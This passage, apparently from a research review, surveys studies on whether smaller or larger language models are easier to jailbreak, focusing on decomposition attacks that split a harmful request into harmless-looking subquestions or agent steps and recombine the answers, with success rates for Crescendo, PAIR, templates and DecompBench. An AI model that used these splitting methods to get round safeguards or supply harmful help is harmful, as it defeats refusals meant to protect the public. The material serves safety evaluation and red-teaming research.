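Extra reasoning also helps models resist attacks other than split requests. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted various attacks better when they reasoned for longer, with some important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same for smaller open models, but longer reasoning made those models less resistant when attackers had access to it.

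But extra reasoning helps some models little. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and that size does not explain the pattern. The difference may come from training. In the high-effort transcripts, GPT-oss-20b spent much of its reasoning recalling rules and checking the request against them, which OpenAI had presumably trained it to do. A model without such training could reason for just as long without recalling any rules. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a different failure in poorly aligned reasoning models, whose internal signs of refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer.

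*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that the decision to refuse is largely fixed when the reasoning starts. The paper did not study jailbreaks directly, and split requests may be an exception, because a model that can see the harm only after joining the fragments has less to base a decision on at the start. The large effect of reasoning effort on GPT-oss suggests that its decisions on these requests were not yet fixed when the reasoning started.

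In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues left each model's reasoning at its default setting, which differs between models. Some of the variation between models, including those from the same family, may therefore come from how long each one reasoned rather than how capable it was.

### Failures that count as safe

The study's main weakness is its broad definition of safety. In the medium-effort transcript about the software flaw, the model produced a long walk-through with some warnings. The judge gave it a 4, so it counted as safe.

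This matters most for weak models, because their irrelevant answers also count as safe. Fu and colleagues ran the control on three models that could reassemble nearly everything, but not on GPT-4o-mini or R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two most likely to fail at reassembly. Their results show that weak models can join easy fragments and comply, but not how often those models fail to join them.

Some models do seem to have missed fragments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety rate on inferred requests rose from 8% with no added text to 22% with 64,000 tokens, and the rate for the thinking version of Qwen3-Next rose from 44% to 60%. Missed fragments would explain these increases, since 64,000 tokens of old books are unlikely to improve a model's judgment. Neither model had a control.

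Two later studies score understanding separately for this reason. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) calls a refusal that shows no sign of recognising the hazard a "blind refusal" and does not count it as genuine safety. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) labels failed comprehension separately. Under either scheme, some responses that Fu and colleagues counted as safe would fall into another category.

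The results may not carry over to other settings either. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) hid instructions split in this fixed way in material that tool-using agents retrieved, and the attack succeeded only 5.1% of the time. All 15 models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

### When the model never needs the whole request

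The difference between answering and judging also helps explain the attack in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*. The paper says the attack works because models fail to reassemble the pieces. The attack divides a harmful request into three smaller questions, turns them into images, and mixes them with images of nine unrelated questions. The instructions tell the model to find the three questions and answer them.

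The model can answer each question alone but fails to put the questions together and assess them as a whole. In Fu and colleagues' test, models had to join the fragments before they could answer, so a failure to join them would have made the attack fail.

The attack was ineffective without the unrelated questions, because the models recognised the harmful request and refused it. They could therefore judge the three questions together when no unrelated ones were added. Old books seem to have had a similar effect in Fu and colleagues' test. In both cases, irrelevant material made harmful answers more likely, and the models were still well able to produce them.

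The attack succeeded more often on larger models. If it worked because models were too weak to see the connection between the pieces, it should have worked best on the smallest ones. On one set of requests, it succeeded 48.1% of the time on the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters, 52.7% on the 8-billion version and 57.6% on the 30-billion version. On a second set, the rates were 42.3%, 47.3% and 48.3%. The larger models may have read the images better or written fuller answers, and any improvement in their judgment was too small to offset this.

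Weaker models seem worse at recognising harm in some settings. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that see what their user sees, and recorded whether they understood why a request was harmful and whether they refused it. Both closed models understood why most of the requests were harmful, but no open model did so for more than about half. For seven models, all open, the most common failure was answering without recognising the harm.

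Even capable models can miss the connection between tasks when they can see all of them. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), coding agents received work in three stages that together created a security flaw. Letting an agent remember all three stages undid only about half of the effect of splitting the work. The attack's success rate fell by 15.4 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.0 points on GPT 5.4, which still completed the harmful sequence 59.8% of the time.

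## What changes when the attacker puts the pieces together?

When the attacker combines the answers, a weak target never receives the whole request, so it can't misread it. It can still make the attack fail by answering the separate questions badly. In the sourdough example, a weak model might understand the question but reply that yeast is most active at 60°C. A user who followed that advice would kill the starter.

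The accidental protection described by the first prediction therefore disappears, and answer quality matters more because errors build up across the answers. Suppose an attack needs five correct answers and the target's errors are independent. A target that answers 95% of these questions correctly will get all five right 77% of the time, compared with 17% for a target that answers 70% correctly. An attacker can reduce the effect of errors by asking overlapping questions, and whoever combines the answers may notice a mistake.

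### What the attacker wants to learn

Glukhov and colleagues (ICLR 2025) reserve the term "decomposition attack" for attacks in which the attacker combines the pieces. They distinguish a *security adversary*, who succeeds only if the model produces a forbidden output, from an *inferential adversary*, who wants to learn something forbidden and can succeed even if every output is acceptable. When the target model joins the fragments itself, it has to write the harmful answer at the end, where an output filter may catch it. The filter has nothing forbidden to catch if an inferential adversary works out that answer from acceptable outputs.

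To measure success, they let an attacking model answer a multiple-choice question before and after it consults the target, and record the probability p that it assigns to the correct option:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

The logarithm measures the proportional gain, and the factor in front of it gives less weight to gains that leave the attacker unsure. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

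The questions came from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and Llama Guard 3 had flagged every one as unsafe. The attacking model wrote three subquestions, put them to Llama 3.1 70B, and extracted the relevant parts of the answers. It then wrote three more based on those answers before answering the original question. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage was 0.95 in biology and 0.48 in chemistry. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.59 in biology and 0.38 in chemistry. PAIR, a well-known jailbreak that keeps rewording a request until the target answers it, leaked less in all four cases, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance.

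This experiment shows that a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can combine answers well enough to benefit from them. Because every answer came from the same 70B target, the experiment didn't test whether a weaker target would leak less.

Glukhov and colleagues also explain the drawback of defending against such an attacker one answer at a time. If a defence limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, k answers can leak up to kε, plus a term for any dependence between them. To keep the total for six independent answers to at most 0.6, a developer has to hold each one to 0.1, including answers to people with a single innocent question. They prove that such limits restrict how useful the model can be to ordinary users.

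### A capable model that refuses and a weak one that doesn't

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024; ICML 2025) pairs a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a less capable one that complies but lacks the ability to fulfil them.

In a harmless version of the attack, a capable tutoring model refuses to write homework essays, and a weak model will write anything but has little knowledge of history. A pupil asks the weak model which questions would help with the essay, asks the tutoring model those questions, and gives the answers to the weak model to write up. The tutoring model has only explained some history, and the weak model could not have written the essay alone.

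In this setting, "weak" usually describes the attacker's own model, not the target. A finding that weak models are useful in decomposition attacks may therefore mean only that they work well as tools for the attacker, which has no bearing on how easy they are to attack.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measure how much the capable model adds with *misuse uplift*, the attack's success rate minus the weak model's success rate on its own. They also object that safety-trained models such as GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks in Jones and colleagues' paper, so an attacker would have no reason to split those tasks.

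Measuring uplift requires questions that weak models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write thousands of candidates and kept about 1%, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to write better subquestions and used it to split each question. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B then combined the answers to the subquestions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

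| Target model | Asked directly | Split | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 68.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 82.0 | 17.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 81.2 | 3.5 |

Splitting helped most against the models that refused the direct question. It barely helped against o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. The attack did worse against GPT-5 than against the less capable o3-mini because GPT-5 refused many of the subquestions, answering only 48.3% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0%.

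### When splitting hurts

A second experiment used GPT-4.1 as the target and the open model Mixtral 8x22B as the attacker's assistant. Accuracy on the refused questions rose with the number of subquestions, but splitting lowered accuracy on the ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 will answer directly. Brown and colleagues conclude that the gains come from help the target would otherwise have refused, not from giving the models more time to reason.

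The loss on ordinary questions occurs because splitting moves the last step of the reasoning from the stronger model to the weaker one, which sees only the answers to some related questions. An attacker accepts this loss to avoid a refusal. With a small model that seldom refuses, asking directly may work better, so a test that uses only split requests can underestimate how much harmful help the model would give.

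In one test from the same study, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subquestions, answered them as the target, and combined the answers. Its accuracy was between 27.6% and 33.2% with 3, 6, 9 or 12 subquestions, whether the ordinary or the retrained version wrote them. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. With the more capable targets in the table, accuracy was between 46% and 82%, although Qwen2.5-7B still combined the answers. The researchers had chosen questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, which explains some of the gap.

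The other test used 126 easier questions, chosen to be too hard for a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B got 40% of these right when asked directly and 84% when the questions were split. Also jailbreaking the subquestions it refused raised this to 87%. A small model can thus be a useful target if it knows enough for the task. However, the model that combined the answers may have already known some of them, so the 84% may not all be due to the target.

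How much a target model adds also depends on which other models the attacker can use. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, got 73% of the harder biology questions right alone and 73% with help from GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B, which refused some of the questions, went from 34% to 71%. An attacker who already has a capable model that complies may gain nothing from a target, even if the target answers the subquestions.

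Subquestions are also hard for filters to detect. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3 could tell prompts derived from refused questions apart from those derived from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60 on subquestions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, used separate agents to split a request, answer the parts and combine the answers. They report success rates often above 90% on models including Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. These rates don't isolate the quality of the small models' subanswers, because the outcome also depends on which model combined them. A stronger model may have corrected or completed the subanswers. If the small model combined them, it had to write the harmful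 answer itself, so the outcome also depended on its willingness to comply once the parts were together. In either case, the rates show that models of this size are capable enough for a splitting attack to work.

### A bound on the difference that scale can make

Liao and colleagues studied the effect of model size theoretically. If the parts of a harmful answer are scattered through the training text, a model that imitates that text better should reproduce them more accurately, even when each question looks harmless.

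Their theorem compares two risks. R(n) is the probability that the combined answer is forbidden when a model of size n answers k harmless-looking questions in separate sessions. R* is the same probability if a perfect imitator of the training data answers them. The third quantity, Δ, is the model's *excess loss*, or how much worse it predicts the perfect imitator's answers than the imitator itself does. If Δ is the same for each question on average, then

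|R(n) − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

The model's risk differs from the perfect imitator's by at most the square root of half the product of the number of questions and the excess loss.

The proof starts with excess loss, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. These divergences add up for independent answers, so k answers have a total divergence of kΔ. Combining the answers can't increase this total, because processing information can't make two sources easier to tell apart. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the probability of any event, including a forbidden answer, to √(D/2), where D is the divergence.

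With five questions and Δ = 0.02, the bound is √0.05, or about 0.22. If R* is 0.50, the model's risk must lie between 0.28 and 0.72. With Δ = 0.4, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. A small loss per token is enough to reach this point because Δ covers a whole answer. In an answer of 80 tokens, an average excess loss of 0.005 per token adds up to 0.4.

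As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that risk rises with scale. The bound limits how far a model's risk can be from R* in either direction, so risk may start above R* and fall as the model improves. If R* is 0.3, a small model with Δ = 0.4 could have a risk of 0.6, and a larger one with Δ = 0.02 a risk of 0.3. If the training data lack the ingredients for a harmful answer, R* is close to zero, and a good enough imitator must be nearly harmless.

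The perfect imitator follows the training data, but developers use safety training to make their models depart from that data by refusing some questions. A model that refuses many subquestions may have a risk far below R*. It will also have a large Δ, so its low risk will be consistent with the theorem but won't follow from it.

A second result is that R(n) is at least e^(−L), where L is the loss on one particular forbidden text. With a loss of 2, the risk is at least 0.14. With a loss of 20, the minimum is only about two in a billion, and all but short texts usually have a larger loss than that. The bound is of little practical use, but it gave the researchers a reason to measure how the loss on a withheld text changes with model size.

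The researchers used a Gemma model to break 100 harmless WikiHow instructions into separate facts. They added the facts, but not the instructions themselves, to a collection of web text and trained small models of five widths on it. Wider models assigned a higher probability to the missing instructions, which suggests that they were better at inferring a whole from scattered parts.

Wider models predict most text better, so the experiment needed a control, but the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of it. According to the main text, the control is a different set of 100 instructions, whose facts were also in the training data. If so, the growing advantage of the original set might mean only that its instructions are easier to predict. The appendix instead describes training models on two collections with different facts and testing them all on the original instructions. In that case,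 the advantage would measure the benefit of having seen the relevant facts, which the argument depends on.

Even on that reading, the experiment tests something different from the attack. In the experiment, the model itself combines facts from its training data. An outside attacker doesn't need the model to do this, because the attacker asks the subquestions and combines the answers.

### Larger and smaller models from the same family

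The second experiment by Liao and colleagues follows the attack more closely. They collected 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed turned each goal into five neutral questions. The target model, the only part of the setup that varied, answered each question separately in one to three sentences. The same Qwen model then combined the answers, with instructions to add nothing of its own. Four judge models compared the combined answers from pairs of targets and chose the answer that would give more practical help towards the goal.

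Larger models won more often than smaller ones in both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. A win required votes from at least three judges, and the win rates exclude goals without such a majority. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how lopsided the individual votes were, calculated from the published kappa and the judges' actual agreement. This is possible because kappa depends partly on how often the judges chose each option. The estimate assumes that ties were rare.

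| Pair | At least three judges agreed (%) | All four agreed (%) | Kappa | Estimated votes for the larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | 87.3 | 54.8 | 0.291 | 78 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 79.5 | 47.0 | 0.287 | 70 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 32B | 95.5 | 75.2 | 0.146 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 1B and 12B | 80.5 | 49.5 | 0.349 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 72.7 | 38.7 | 0.341 | unclear |
| Gemma 3 1B and 27B | 84.2 | 56.3 | 0.370 | 74 |

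The low kappa for the comparison between the smallest and largest Qwen models is misleading. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and chance alone would produce a lot here because nearly all the votes went the same way. The comparison between the two larger Gemma models is less reliable. If four judges picked between the two models at random, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, not far below the 72.7% observed, and the figures are consistent only if the judges also declared a fair number of ties.

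The judges agreed least when comparing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model. All four agreed on only 20.5% of the goals, and kappa was 0.066. The ranking of these two models is therefore very uncertain, unlike the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models.

The researchers also counted refusals among the 3,000 answers from each target. Four judges separately scored each combined answer from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was.

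| Target model | Full refusals (%) | Partial refusals (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.20 | 1.23 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.73 | 4.47 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.17 | 4.10 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.87 | 3.50 | 0.915 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.20 | 11.20 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.37 | 8.70 | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.07 | 4.97 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 19.23 | 0.980 |

The smallest Qwen model refused almost nothing (98.6% of its answers contained no refusal), but its answers were the least useful to the attacker. The largest refused slightly more often (94.7% contained no refusal) but was still more dangerous because its answers were better. Answer quality had to improve by only about 4% to offset the extra refusals.

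Full refusals seem to help. DeepSeek-Chat gave the most, and it lost more often than it won against the two larger models in each family. Partial refusals, in which the model declines or warns but also gives some relevant information that the combining model can use, helped much less. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.23% of the questions, more than any other target, and still had the highest score.

The scores are too high to take at face value. Between 69% and 90% of each judge's scores were the maximum, and even a model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.845. The judges rated how convincing an answer was, not whether it was true, so a small model's confident mistakes could score well. The combining model may also have drawn on its own knowledge despite its instructions. At 14 billion parameters, it is larger than four of the six Qwen and Gemma targets, so an attacker who had it would probably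 have little use for a 0.6B model's answers. Liao and colleagues did not compare the results with what an attacker could get by asking directly, and no human experts checked them.

The experiment is good evidence that larger target models give an attacker better material, at least if we compare the smallest model in each family with the largest. It can't show how much a small target adds to what the attacker already has.

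### Agents that combine the pieces in shared files

When the target is an agent, an attack may work without anyone combining answers. Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench, the benchmark of 253 harmful tasks mentioned earlier, around actions such as editing databases and moving files. GPT-4o split each task into an average of six steps. The agent received one step at a time, and the researchers erased its memory of the conversation after each one. Only the files and databases it had changed carried over, so the harm built up there.

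The agent never has to recover the overall goal, but each step has to produce the result the next one needs. Three guard models classified about 97% of the steps as harmless when shown each one alone. Six of the seven agents refused at least 88% of the tasks when given them whole, but none refused more than 17% once the tasks were split.

The table gives the results for split tasks, in percent. Completing a task means passing every check. The last column leaves out tasks in which the agent refused a step.

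| Agent | Refused a step | Checks passed | Tasks completed | Completed, if no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | 87.4 | 68.3 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2 | 87.2 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.1 | 77.5 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.5 | 72.8 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.6 | 70.2 | 48.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.6 | 61.9 | 42.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.8 | 64.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |

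Success does not rise steadily with capability. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, completed the fewest tasks, even though it refused the least. The cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed the most, and the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed far fewer than they did.

Refusals explain only part of that drop. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and still 15 points lower after excluding tasks with refusals. The same exclusion narrows the gap between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 only from 25 points to 23. After reading the agents' records, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the newer models' failures to overthinking. But they count a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines. An agent that noticed something suspicious and quietly did a safer version of the step would seem to have made a mistake, so some of the difference may reflect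 caution.

Qwen3-Coder-30B's failures are easier to interpret, because about 3% of them were refusals and the rest were failures of execution. Its errors also built up over a sequence of steps. Its pass rate on checks was 23 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, but its task completion rate was 36 points lower, because a single failed check is enough to fail a task.

Some of these errors resemble a failure to join fragments, although they happen between steps. In one of GPT-5-mini's failed tasks, the agent had to get three pieces of information from different employees, each needed for the next request. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value. Every later step relied on that value, and the agent reported success throughout.

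Splitting the harmful tasks still raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's completion rate from 15.7% to 32.0%. The model already attempted most of the tasks when they were given whole, so part of the gain may come from simpler instructions. The benchmark has no comparable result for a much weaker agent. Kothamasu and her co-authors tested the non-refusing Llama 3.1 8B model only on whole tasks, and it failed them all, so we don't know how many it could complete one step at a time.

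## Are smaller models easier to jailbreak in general?

Less capable models are more likely to answer a plain harmful request, but they are often harder to break with attacks that take some skill to follow. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 open models from 15 families, none with more than 5 billion parameters. They sent each model 70 harmful questions, plainly and with 11 kinds of jailbreak, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers.

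They then compared the models' success rates with their size, the amount of text they were trained on, and their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The table gives the rank correlations. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

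| Attack | Size | Training text | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.21 | −0.49* | −0.71* |
| Added meaningless text (PEZ) | −0.17 | −0.52* | −0.60* |
| Evolved jailbreak template (AutoDAN) | 0.44* | −0.02 | 0.36* |
| Template with a tuned ending (SimpleAdaptive) | 0.50* | 0.15 | 0.55* |
| Gradual conversation (Crescendo) | 0.41* | 0.14 | 0.54* |
| Average of all 12 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.33 |

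Size barely predicted how a model handled plain requests, since a correlation of −0.21 is too small to distinguish from zero, but MMLU scores predicted it well. With the last three attacks, both correlations turned positive, so the larger and more knowledgeable models were easier to break. These opposite trends largely cancel out in the average over all 12 attacks.

The formula success = r × c × a may explain this. Almost any model can understand a plain request, so success depends mostly on whether the model refuses. Crescendo starts with harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful goal over several turns, so the target model must also keep track of where the conversation is going. Of the 12 attacks, Crescendo is the most similar to a split request.

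Wang and colleagues suspected that the weakest models were giving irrelevant answers, so they had another model score how relevant each response was to the harmful goal. The families that best resisted the complex attacks had the lowest scores, and their scores dropped the most between plain requests and jailbreaks. The smaller MobiLlama model, with half a billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 53% of plain requests but 1.4% under Crescendo. Refusals might also score low for relevance, but a model that answers half of all plain requests is unlikely to have refused nearly all the disguised ones. Encoded requests can fail in the same way. The attack in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) got little but gibberish from smaller and older hosted models.

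The reversal also appears within a single model family, Qwen3. Plain requests succeeded less often on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the 0.6-billion-parameter one (20% versus 36%), but the jailbreaks Crescendo (46% versus 30%) and SimpleAdaptive (96% versus 41%) succeeded more often.

The correlation of −0.71 does not show that knowledge itself helps a model refuse. Many of the models that answered plain requests most readily, such as TinyLlama and Dolly, also have low MMLU scores, and their developers may have done less safety training than Google or Microsoft. Training can also make a large difference between models of the same size. The study's seven versions of TinyLlama all have 1.1 billion parameters, but their average success rates ranged from 26% to 59%.

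### Larger siblings that do worse

Several studies have found that the larger of two related models is easier to jailbreak. Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, used contrasting questions to attack five pairs of models, with 50 requests from each of three datasets. The attack succeeded more often on the larger models, by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on the three datasets. One pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, is a poor test of size because the models belong to different generations.

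Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models being better at following instructions. They give one example but do not test the explanation. Results from Wang and colleagues partly support it. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, correlated significantly with attack success for SimpleAdaptive (0.50), but not for AutoDAN (0.32) or Crescendo (0.29). Many of the small models have no published IFEval score, which makes a real correlation harder to detect.

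Larger models may be easier to jailbreak with contrasting questions, even if they can recognise the harm. Across three datasets, this attack succeeded on 58% to 86% of requests to GPT-4o. When Sachdeva and colleagues told the model to work out the intent of each request before answering, the success rate fell to zero on all three.

In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that plant invented earlier turns in a conversation. The attacks succeeded more often on larger models in every family they compared except Llama 3. They assume that models in the same family have the same safety training, because one team released them at about the same time, and argue that a larger model's greater usefulness then comes at the expense of safety. They suggest that Llama 3 is an exception because its 70-billion-parameter version has more recent training data and so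 perhaps newer safety data. They tested neither explanation, and the second undermines the first, because if the two Llama 3 models had different safety training, models within the other families may have too.

Meng and colleagues also ran four older attacks for comparison, and the results show no general trend with size. On AdvBench, they tested six attacks on four pairs of siblings, which gives 24 comparisons. Under one of their two judges, the larger sibling was easier to break in 13 and the smaller in 11, though some of the differences are tiny. PAIR, which keeps rewording a request, worked better on the larger sibling in all four pairs. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and sets it inside an ordinary task, worked better on the smaller sibling in all four.

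Even the same attack can give opposite trends in different studies. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *EasyJailbreak* that ReNeLLM worked better on larger models. Its success rate rose from 31% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 69% on the 13-billion-parameter version, and from 77% to 87% for the same sizes of Vicuna. Averaged over 11 attacks, success rates were about 6 percentage points higher on the larger version in both families. Without one attack that uses encoded requests, this gap shrinks to 3 points for Llama 2 and 2 for Vicuna.

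*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, it found no relationship between a model's size and how easily it was jailbroken. The study concluded that training data and methods mattered more than size.

### Smaller siblings that do worse

Other tests show a steep trend in the opposite direction. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 12 models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows the results for two families, in percent. Unclear replies are those that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

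| Model | Plain request | In a template | Unclear replies | Template success minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 15.3 |

The last column is a harsh test that assumes the judge wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success. Under this assumption, the 20-point gap between the two smaller Qwen models almost disappears, but both are still far easier to jailbreak than the 72-billion-parameter version.

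The remaining gap coincides with a change in test conditions, because Pal ran the models with fewer than 8 billion parameters locally, in compressed form, and the larger ones through hosted services. Compression probably doesn't explain the gap, since Wang and colleagues found that it made Qwen2.5 models slightly harder to jailbreak. Hosting alone doesn't make a model safe either. Attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time against Mixtral, a hosted model with 47 billion parameters, but only 25.4% of the time against Phi-3.5-mini, a local model with 3.8 billion. Still, Pal did not run any model both ways, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of the test conditions.

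The templates had a fairly similar effect on all 12 models. They raised the success rate by 59 points on the smallest Qwen model and 11 on the largest, but most of that difference comes from the smallest model's higher starting point. They multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 18 on the smallest model and by 8 on the largest. Pal estimates that the judge's errors could explain nearly all of the average difference in this multiplier between small and large models.

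*JailBound* (2026) found that the models most vulnerable to jailbreaks were mid-sized for their families, with 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma. We would expect this pattern if the smallest models often misunderstand attacks and the largest often refuse them, but differences in safety training could produce the same pattern.

### How much effort it takes

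Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, tested 40 open models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their attack uses a model's internal workings to tune a prompt over many rounds. It eventually succeeded on every request for every model, so they compared how hard the models were to break by the average number of rounds needed.

Larger models generally needed more rounds. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rose steadily from 1.95 for the smallest model to 55.61 for the largest. Across all 40 models, the rank correlation between size and the published averages is about 0.5, so size explains only part of the variation.

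Models of similar size differed as much as the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models did. Llama 3.1 8B took 1.59 rounds and Gemma 7B took 55.35. GPT-oss-20b took the most rounds, 64.96, which Xiu and colleagues link to its strong safety training. Two larger models, with 32 billion parameters each, took only 11.28 and 6.14 rounds. Xiu and colleagues conclude that size is a significant predictor, but that model family and safety training also matter.

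The number of rounds may also reflect how hard a model is to optimise against, which isn't the same as how well it refuses. An older attack that also tunes a prompt using a model's internals showed the opposite trend. Its success rate rose from 33% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 55% on one with 32 billion, according to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025).

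### What else differs between siblings

Safety training can outweigh the differences that these studies attribute to size. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a MiniCPM model with about 2 billion parameters. The version with an extra stage of training on preferred answers gave harmful answers to 46% of plain requests, compared with 19% for the version without it. They also tested three 1.5-billion-parameter models that had learned from larger reasoning models. The average attack success rate was 29% for the model trained without specific safety examples, and 7% and 2% for the two trained with them.

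Filters can have a similar effect. Placing Llama Guard 3-1B in front of the 59 small models roughly halved the success rate of most attacks. A hosted model with such a filter could look twice as safe as an identical model without one. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, attacks on the closed models had an average success rate of 45%, compared with 66% for the open ones. But the attacks worked about as often on GPT-4 (33%) as on the open 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (31%).

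Jailbreak success also depends on the attacker's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of models. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A study that uses the same attacking model throughout may therefore make the strongest targets look safer than they would be against a stronger attacker. A weak attacker can't explain why Crescendo worked better on the more capable small models, because the attacker was GPT-4o, which is more capable than any of them.

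*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared how much computing power it takes to attack a model with how much it takes to train the model to resist. Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested, although the trends suggest that defenders might eventually gain it as models with this training get larger. The models only classified text, for example as spam, so the results may not apply to jailbreaks that elicit harmful answers.

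Chance differences in training affect jailbreak results more than most comparisons allow for. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried 91 jailbreak templates on models with 1 billion parameters. The models had the same training data and safety training but differed in their random starting values and the order of the data. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another in only 27% of pairs. Which prompts broke a model also depended on its training run at 150 million and 300 million parameters. An attack tuned on one model will therefore tend to work less well on another from a different run, even if the two are equally safe overall.

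Random differences in the initial training accounted for about a third of the variation in how often the models were jailbroken, and the order of examples in the safety training for about a fifth. A comparison of two siblings cannot separate these effects from the effect of size, and this includes the sibling pairs tested on inferred requests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* compared seven models, which is still too few. It found a correlation of −0.64 between size and jailbreak success, but a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight.

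### A comparison that holds up

Most of these objections don't apply to the reversal Wang and colleagues found, because the same models faced both kinds of attack. A larger Qwen3 model resisted plain requests better than a smaller one but resisted Crescendo worse. If it simply had better safety training, it should have resisted both better. Developers could have produced this pattern by training their larger models specifically against plain requests, but the same reversal appears in the correlations across 15 families.

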